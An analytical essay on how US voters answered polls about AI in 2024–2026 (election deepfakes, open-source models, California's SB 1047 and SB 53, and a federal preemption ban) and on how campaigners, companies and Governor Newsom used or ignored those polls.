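Voters also wanted to punish candidates who used digitally altered media. In the Elon poll, 46% would bar or remove an offender from office, 36% preferred criminal prosecution, 12% a serious fine and only 4% no penalty. The question described a candidate proven to have acted "maliciously and intentionally", which left little reason for leniency. It covered any digitally altered photo, video or audio, so the answers reflect views of dishonest candidates more than views of AI.

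A few polls covered AI tools themselves as well as their misuse. In AIPI's *Voters Favor Caution with Dual-Use AI*, from March, 53% said nobody should ever develop a model that could make riveting films but also fake videos smearing public figures. Only 33% said the same of a model that could do medical research but also create more powerful biological weapons. Biological weapons are far more dangerous than smear videos, so respondents must also have been weighing benefits, and they evidently valued medical research more than films.

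Governor Newsom signed three California laws on election deepfakes on 17 September, 12 days before he vetoed SB 1047. One required disclosure in political advertising, another prohibited deceptive AI content about candidates, and the third made platforms liable if they did not promptly remove such content. By late September, a lawsuit was challenging the second and third laws on free-speech grounds. According to The American Prospect (2026), most state laws on political deepfakes require disclosure but do not limit the use of deepfakes.

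### Did people really see more deepfakes?

In the August YouGov poll, 58% of voters believed they had seen AI-generated political content in their social media feeds, up from 47% in June. With samples of this size, the rise is too large to be due to chance, but it is weak evidence that more people had seen such content, because people miss convincing fakes and can mistake real pictures for fakes when they are suspicious.

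The second error could easily be more common. *Measuring Generative AI Content in Political Campaigns* (2026) cites research finding that roughly 12% of the images in ordinary users' posts about the election on X were AI-generated. Someone who looked at 100 such images and judged 60% of each kind correctly would recognise about seven of the 12 AI images but wrongly suspect about 35 of the other 88. About five in six of the images they thought were AI-generated would not be.

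News coverage can raise the number too. In August, Donald Trump shared an AI-generated image of his opponent, Kamala Harris, presiding over a Soviet-style convention. Bernard notes that public argument about such images may have made people more likely to notice them, or to assume they had seen some. He also points out that many of them work like political cartoons and aren't meant to fool anyone, so someone who has seen one hasn't necessarily seen an attempt to deceive.

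Suspicion of deepfakes can also help a politician deny a genuine recording. In its March poll, AIPI asked what people would believe if audio emerged of a politician accepting a bribe and the politician said it was fake. 65% would think AI had produced the audio if the politician were Biden, and 58% would if it were Trump. Respondents apparently had to choose between real and fake, so these figures include guesses, but they suggest that a denial would have had a good chance of working.

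### How much did deepfakes matter?

The most detailed study of the year's deepfakes, the Knight First Amendment Institute's *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*, found much less deception than the polls had led people to expect. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan reviewed every case in WIRED's database of AI use in elections worldwide. Half of the cases weren't deceptive, according to Schneier's *Deepfakes and the 2024 US Election*. For each of the 39 that were, Kapoor and Narayanan estimated the cost of making something similar without AI, for example by hiring a video editor or a voice actor. Reason reports that the cost was never more than a few hundred dollars. The researchers concluded that the demand for false stories matters more than the supply of tools for making them.

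A database of known cases leaves out undetected deepfakes, and a count of cases does not measure how many people each one reached. The cost comparison also works less well for large volumes, where AI's advantage is greatest. Still, *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes* is consistent with *Generative Propaganda* (2025), which describes the use of AI in 2024 to make people believe in made-up events as more limited than researchers had expected, with several important exceptions.

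None of this work measures votes directly, so it can't rule out that a deepfake changed the result of a close local race. But the evidence on persuasion makes a large effect on the presidential result unlikely. *Measuring Generative AI Content in Political Campaigns* summarises earlier research as showing that deepfakes are more likely to erode trust in elections and the media than to change opinions of any one candidate. In the Reuters Institute's *Generative AI and elections*, two researchers who had reviewed the evidence argued that people had overestimated AI's influence on election outcomes. Their review, *Don't Panic Yet*, warns that alarm about AI could itself reduce trust in democracy.

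The 78% who expected AI abuses to affect the outcome were therefore probably wrong about 2024. The rules they wanted could still be reasonable, because voters can object to a fake even if it doesn't change the result. Later elections could also be different. AI has become a normal campaign tool, and advertisers have spent nearly $80 million broadcasting AI-made advertisements in the 2026 election cycle.

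### Where the worry came from

If deepfakes were fairly rare, being deceived by them can't explain why most people were worried. Yan, Morrow and colleagues (2025) looked for other explanations in *The origin of public concerns over AI supercharging misinformation*, which surveyed 1,000 American adults. In August 2023, five months before the New Hampshire robocall, 83.4% were at least somewhat concerned that AI could be used to spread misinformation during the election. Pew found almost the same share, 82%, a year later. The samples and questions differ, but the robocall evidently didn't create the concern.

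People who had used tools such as ChatGPT were about as concerned as people who had not. Those who saw news about AI more often were more concerned, with each step up a seven-point frequency scale associated with 28% higher odds of concern. This link is clear but modest. If 80% of people at one step were concerned, about 84% would be at the next.

Yan and colleagues also found that people who got AI news from television had 47% higher odds of concern, and the link was strongest among those aged 65 and over. This finding is less certain because the result only just passed the usual threshold for significance, and television was one of seven news sources they tested. With seven tests, there is roughly a 30% chance that at least one will look significant by luck.

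The survey can't show that the news caused the worry, as Yan and colleagues acknowledge. Worried people may follow the subject more closely. But since direct experience of AI made so little difference, people were probably worried about what they had heard AI could do, and polls that listed its possible abuses would have elicited strong concern.

### Open-source AI

Supporters of open-source AI models, which anyone can download, run and modify, argue that openness encourages innovation and reduces the power of the biggest technology companies. Critics reply that criminals and hostile states can download the models too, and that a developer cannot take back a dangerous model once others have copies.

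AIPI's first result came in September 2023, from a YouGov poll of 1,118 voters. *Poll Shows Voters Oppose Open Sourcing AI Models* reports that 47% opposed open-sourcing powerful models, 23% supported it, and 30% took neither side. AIPI explained in a note that open-sourcing a model typically means releasing its weights, the numbers it learned in training. It expected most respondents not to know the term "weights", so it simplified the question "at a slight cost of technical precision".

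In late June 2024, AIPI polled 1,040 Americans and shared the results with TIME. Three-quarters of both Democrats and Republicans preferred "taking a careful controlled approach" to "moving forward on AI as fast as possible" so that the United States would be first to get extremely powerful AI. The careful approach meant preventing the release of tools that terrorists and foreign adversaries could use against the country. The question is a poor test of views on openness, because someone who supports open models could choose the careful approach and deny that current models are such tools.

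In the same poll, about 63% thought it should be illegal to export powerful AI models to potential adversaries such as China, while 14% disagreed. A strict export ban would rule out open release, because anyone in China can download a model that an American company publishes openly. Few respondents are likely to have made that connection. TIME wrote only that voters "may be broadly skeptical" of open-source AI, and it defined the term as releasing a model's source code, while AIPI's definition referred to the weights.

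In July, AIPI asked nearly 1,000 people about the AI policies of Trump and his allies. Trump had promised to repeal Biden's executive order on AI, and the Republican platform included the pledge (Fortune, 2024). The Politico newsletter *What voters want on AI from Trump* (Robertson, 2024) reported that only 43% of Republicans favoured the repeal. When AIPI offered three approaches to regulation, 29% of all respondents wanted rules "as strict as possible", 38% wanted to remove barriers but add safety rules, 4% wanted to remove all regulations and 29% were not sure.

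In two other questions from July, support for the option that addressed competition with China depended on the alternative. When the choice was between keeping the United States ahead of China on AI and keeping Americans safe from AI, safety won by 15 points. AIPI also offered a choice between more secure models that would protect against Chinese competition and less secure models that might protect free speech, and the more secure models won by 43 points.

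Robertson took the 43-point margin as a sign that few voters shared the free-speech case for open models, which Trump's running mate, JD Vance, had made. That is hard to judge because the question's wording describes the models that might protect free speech as "less secure", which supporters dispute, arguing that openness helps researchers make AI safer. On a more direct question, only 31% of Trump voters agreed with Vance that open source was a solution to political bias in AI, though some of the rest may have had no opinion.

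The fairest question came from the poll that AIPI designed with Dean Ball, an opponent of SB 1047. It included each side's main worry and didn't describe either side's preferred policy unflatteringly. According to AIPI, 54% of likely California voters were more concerned about bad actors using AI for malicious purposes, and 31% were more concerned about power becoming concentrated in big technology companies and closed models. These answers don't show which rules voters wanted. Someone who fears misuse more may still want most models to be open and support restrictions only on the most dangerous.

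Most of the people who gave these answers knew little about the subject. In Yan and colleagues' 2023 survey, only 21% could name the latest version of ChatGPT, which had received far more publicity than model weights. Explaining a term in the question helps, but the explanation then heavily influences the answers. The results are reasonable evidence that misuse worried more Americans than monopoly did, and that words such as "powerful", "China" and "terrorists" made them cautious. They are weak evidence that the public wanted a ban on publishing model weights, which would also affect researchers and small companies.

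Supporters of open models do not appear to have published a comparable national poll in 2024. They could have asked whether a few large companies should control the most powerful AI, and many people who told AIPI they opposed open-sourcing might well have said no.

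## How did politicians, companies and campaigners use the polls?

AIPI, founded by Daniel Colson, conducts polls to change policy and says so in its press releases. It wants to "gauge and shape public opinion" on AI. It plans to use polling to establish itself as an expert on AI policy and so build relationships with lawmakers. AIPI reasons that politicians have an incentive to slow AI down because most voters favour doing so. But it concedes that AI is "less salient as a political issue than other topics", meaning that it matters less to voters, whichever side they take when asked.

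### A quick poll and a large number

AIPI polled quickly, asking about deepfakes four days after a federal ruling on them and about Anthropic's SB 1047 amendments 12 days after the company proposed them. These polls took a day or two and reached about a thousand people online. The releases led with a large majority, and Colson often told politicians what to conclude from it. AIPI shared one poll with TIME, and Politico covered another. Polling this quickly gave lawmakers figures while they were still deciding, but it left little time to test the questions, and a one-day poll misses people who are slower to respond.

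On 15 January 2024, AIPI asked 1,021 voters to choose between two imaginary candidates in their district. One supported regulating AI because they saw large risks, and the other wanted a hands-off approach from the government because they saw significant potential economic benefits. The candidate who favoured regulation won by 76% to 24%, and 71% of Republicans chose that candidate. Colson said the poll should be a "wake-up call for elected officials".

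The poll's imaginary candidates differed only on AI, while real ones also differ on taxes, crime and much else. If 2% of voters would switch candidates because of AI, and they split 76 to 24, the candidate who favoured regulation would gain about one percentage point. The poll measured the split but not the share who would switch, and a politician needs to know both.

Another answer in the same poll suggests that the share was small. When AIPI asked whether people trusted Biden or Trump more on AI, the largest group, 36%, was not sure. Colson reasonably took this as a sign that AI had not yet divided voters along party lines, but people also usually know whom they trust on the issues that decide their vote. AIPI also reported that 73% expected AI to become a more important political issue for them and 27% expected it to become less important. AIPI gave no figure for "about the same", so the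 73% probably includes people who expected little change.

AIPI's poll could help politicians choose their words. It showed respondents quotes about AI without naming the politicians behind them. Senator Ted Cruz's dismissive remarks did worst, while calls from politicians of both parties for responsible regulation did well.

### Polls as ammunition over SB 1047

Supporters of SB 1047 had the first poll and used it early. In June, more than 140 startup founders signed a letter opposing the bill, which was organised by Y Combinator, a firm that invests in young companies. Supporters said the public was on their side and cited the 77% figure from David Binder Research's poll, according to Gardiner and Korte (2024) in *‘Little Tech’ brings a big flex to Sacramento*, an edition of Politico's California newsletter.

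Other campaigners spread AIPI's July result. In the Future of Life Institute's *Poll Shows Broad Popularity of CA SB1047 to Regulate AI* (2024), Anthony Aguirre, who heads the campaign group, said the data confirmed that opponents' "disinformation" had had little effect. A single poll can't show that, because AIPI had no earlier figure to compare the July result with, and support might have been higher without the opponents' campaign.

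Politico's California newsletter reported the California Chamber of Commerce's poll result just before the Assembly voted in late August, and the Chamber published the full results only later that day, according to The American Prospect. Legislators who read the newsletter before then could not check what the Chamber had told respondents, though the newsletter did mention that other polls had found very different results. The poll evidently deterred few members, as the Assembly passed the bill by 49 votes to 15.

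Senator Wiener also used polls. In *Senator Wiener's Landmark AI Bill Passes Assembly*, a release from his office, a lobbyist for one of the bill's sponsors said that the "vast majority of Californians" supported the bill. After the Senate's final vote of 29 to 9, his office wrote in *Senator Wiener's Landmark AI Bill Heads to the Governor* that polls had "repeatedly shown overwhelming, bipartisan support", without giving figures or naming a pollster.

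Most polls had found majority support, including among Republicans, but "overwhelming" describes the sponsor's 77% better than AIPI's 59% to 70%. Wiener's office also wrote that tech workers were even more likely than the general public to support the bill, but AIPI's July poll included too few tech workers to establish that.

Once the bill reached Newsom, the sponsors used polls to press him to sign it. Economic Security Project Action led its September release with the share of voters nationwide who wanted him to sign. Most of those voters lived outside California, so they could vote for or against him only if he ran for president. The release also cited a Latino Community Foundation poll in which 75% of the state's Latino voters supported the bill. A campaign page, *Urge Governor Newsom to sign SB1047 into law*, presented polls showing bipartisan support and asked whether he would "cave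 to billionaire pressure".

### The questions about Anthropic's amendments

AIPI also used a poll to defend particular clauses. Anthropic (2024) wrote to the Assembly's appropriations committee on 23 July that it would support SB 1047 only if legislators amended it. The company wanted developers to publish safety plans but did not want the state to dictate their contents. It argued that nobody yet knew the best safety practices, so a new state agency might enforce the wrong ones. Under its proposal, a developer would share liability if a poor safety plan contributed to a catastrophe.

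In its poll of 4–5 August, AIPI asked about several of these proposals:

| Issue | Position closer to the existing bill (%) | Position closer to Anthropic's (%) |
|---|---|---|
| When to enforce | Enforce safety standards before harm occurs: 69 | Hold companies liable only after catastrophic harm: 17 |
| Whistleblower protection | Broad, including contractors: 69 | Narrow, direct employees only: 17 |
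| New state office for advanced models | Keep: 56 | Remove: 16 |
| Published safety plans | No redactions: 51 | Allow redactions: 25 |

Colson described the results as an "undeniable public mandate" for the version that tech companies "haven't gotten their hands on". AIPI summarised the whistleblower proposal fairly well, but its release oversimplified the enforcement proposal. Anthropic would have let the state act before any harm occurred if a company failed to publish or follow a safety plan, lied about it, or created an imminent risk of catastrophe. A respondent who chose "before harm" might have been content with that.

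Legislators did not follow the poll on the two largest changes to the bill. The committee passed an amended version on 15 August, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #40*. The San Francisco broadcaster KQED reported that the amendments dropped the planned state office and ended the attorney general's power to sue over negligent safety practices before a catastrophe. Wiener told KQED he made the changes largely to improve the bill's chances with lawmakers and Newsom, given the state's budget deficit. The bill kept broad whistleblower protections, as most respondents had wanted.

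Anthropic (2024) wrote to Newsom on 21 August that the new version of the bill was about halfway between the original and Anthropic's own proposal. Chief executive Dario Amodei judged that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", but said the company was not certain. He still worried that the attorney general could seek court orders before any harm occurred, and that state rules for auditors could become too rigid.

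Support in AIPI's polling rose from 65% to 70% during August, though it should have fallen after these changes if voters had firmly wanted the stricter version. AIPI's short description of the bill covered only safety tests and liability for catastrophes, which was fairly close to Anthropic's own proposal. The August answers on individual clauses therefore look more like a general preference for caution than a mandate for those clauses.

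### What the companies argued from

Anthropic cited no opinion polls in either of its letters, although published polls supported its view that AI needed safety rules. OpenAI (2024), which opposed the bill, cited none either. It argued that national security was a federal matter, that a patchwork of state laws would slow innovation, and that engineers and companies might leave California. To show that others shared its concerns, OpenAI quoted Representative Zoe Lofgren and cited Nancy Pelosi's opposition.

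The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, the main national business lobby, came closest to using a poll when it told Newsom in *U S Chamber of Commerce Newsom Letter SB 1047* (2024) that 60% of small businesses believed AI would help them. That figure comes from a survey of businesses about the technology, and they could hold that view and still favour safety tests for the largest models. The California Chamber's poll, the only one that favoured opponents of the bill, became public only about a week after these letters.

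Google and Meta also sent Wiener letters raising concerns. Meta argued that the bill would make California unfavourable to AI development, according to the news site ThePrint. Industry groups made a similar economic argument in NetChoice's *SB 1047 Joint Veto Letter to Newsom* (2024), calling the catastrophic harms "theoretical" and the damage to California's innovation economy "all too real".

### Why a popular bill could fail

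In his veto message, published by the Office of the Governor of California, Newsom objected to the design of SB 1047. He said it covered only the largest and most expensive models, though smaller ones might prove just as dangerous, and so could give people a "false sense of security". He also objected that the bill would apply strict standards to a large model's most basic functions without considering whether the model was used in a high-risk setting. He agreed with Wiener that California should not wait for a catastrophe and accepted that the state might have to act alone.

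Newsom did not mention the polls or the bill's popularity. Wiener replied that the governor was criticising the bill both for going too far and for not going far enough. In *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*, from Wiener's office, Teri Olle of Economic Security Project Action's California branch said the veto exposed a "dangerous disconnect" between public interest and policy.

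Low salience would explain how Newsom could veto the bill without much political damage. A voter who supports a bill when a pollster describes it may never learn of the veto, or may care more about housing costs. According to Rosenblatt's figures, only 32% of respondents had a strong view of the bill either way, even after reading the Chamber's heated description. Term limits also prevented Newsom from running for governor again.

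Newsom could also defend his record on AI regulation. He had signed more than a dozen AI bills in the 30 days before the veto, including the deepfake laws, and on the day of the veto he announced that he was working with Fei-Fei Li and other experts on AI safeguards, according to Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024). AIPI's January question could have presented him as the candidate who supported regulating AI.

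Supporters of SB 1047 blamed lobbying for Newsom's veto. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz hired Jason Kinney, a lobbyist close to Newsom, to press for a veto, and Y Combinator also hired a lobbyist with ties to Newsom, The American Prospect reported. OpenAI hired its first lobbyist in Sacramento that spring, according to KQED. The investor Ron Conway apparently lobbied against the bill too, according to Astral Codex Ten, which cites anonymous supporters of the bill. Conway had given $200,000 in 2021 to help Newsom survive a recall election.

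These facts show that opponents had access to Newsom, but they don't establish that lobbying changed his mind. He may have found the opponents' arguments convincing or reached the same view on his own. Still, lobbying and the issue's low importance to voters could together help explain his decision. A governor can side with donors more easily when few voters are watching, so lobbyists would have needed less influence than on an issue that decides elections.

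### Later fights over state laws

In late September 2025, Newsom signed another of Wiener's bills, SB 53. It requires the largest AI companies to publish their safety plans and report the most serious incidents, and it protects whistleblowers. Wiener's office said in *WHAT THEY ARE SAYING* that the bill followed recommendations from the expert group Newsom had convened after the veto.

Public opinion can't explain why Newsom vetoed the 2024 bill but signed SB 53, because most Californians favoured safety rules in both years. The *Carnegie California AI Survey* (Klaus, Baldassare and colleagues, 2025) found that majorities of the 1,601 adults questioned in June and July 2025 put safety ahead of innovation and wanted the government to require safety tests and detailed plans for preventing harm. The bills differ more obviously, since SB 53 relies mainly on disclosure. But SB 53 also covers only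 the most advanced models, so Newsom's objection to singling out large models was probably not decisive in 2024, unless the experts later changed his mind.

In Washington, campaigners used a poll to defend state AI laws in general. Common Sense Media published its May 2025 poll of 1,022 voters while the Senate was considering the ten-year ban on such laws. It found that 59% of voters opposed the ban. Among Republicans, 50% opposed it and 31% supported it. A larger share of voters, 81%, agreed that states shouldn't have to "sit on the sidelines for a full decade", but that wording is leading. When asked who should regulate AI, 73% chose both the states and the federal government, an option missing from the main 2024 questions on the subject.

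On 1 July, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban from the budget bill, according to *AI Legislative Update* (2025). The result matched the poll, but that does not show that the poll caused it. Common Sense Media was also leading a coalition of 77 organisations against the ban, and senators may have had other reasons for their votes.

By July 2026, the AI company Anthropic was also using polls. It sponsored one in Massachusetts, which the MassINC Polling Group released days before a scheduled state Senate debate on AI safety rules. According to the Boston broadcaster GBH, 75% of voters supported the proposed regulation, while support for nine specific measures averaged 56%. Like AIPI and the sponsors of SB 1047 in 2024, Anthropic was arguing that voters wanted their state to act.

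Some evidence suggests that AI has also become more salient. GZERO Media (2026) reported that in a survey of more than 18,000 people in 15 countries, just over a third ranked AI development among their top concerns for the next five years, putting it ahead of immigration and energy security. This survey measures priorities better than AIPI's two-candidate question because it compared AI with other worries. It doesn't show how many Americans would change their vote over AI, since people could have several top concerns and the figure covers all 15 countries.
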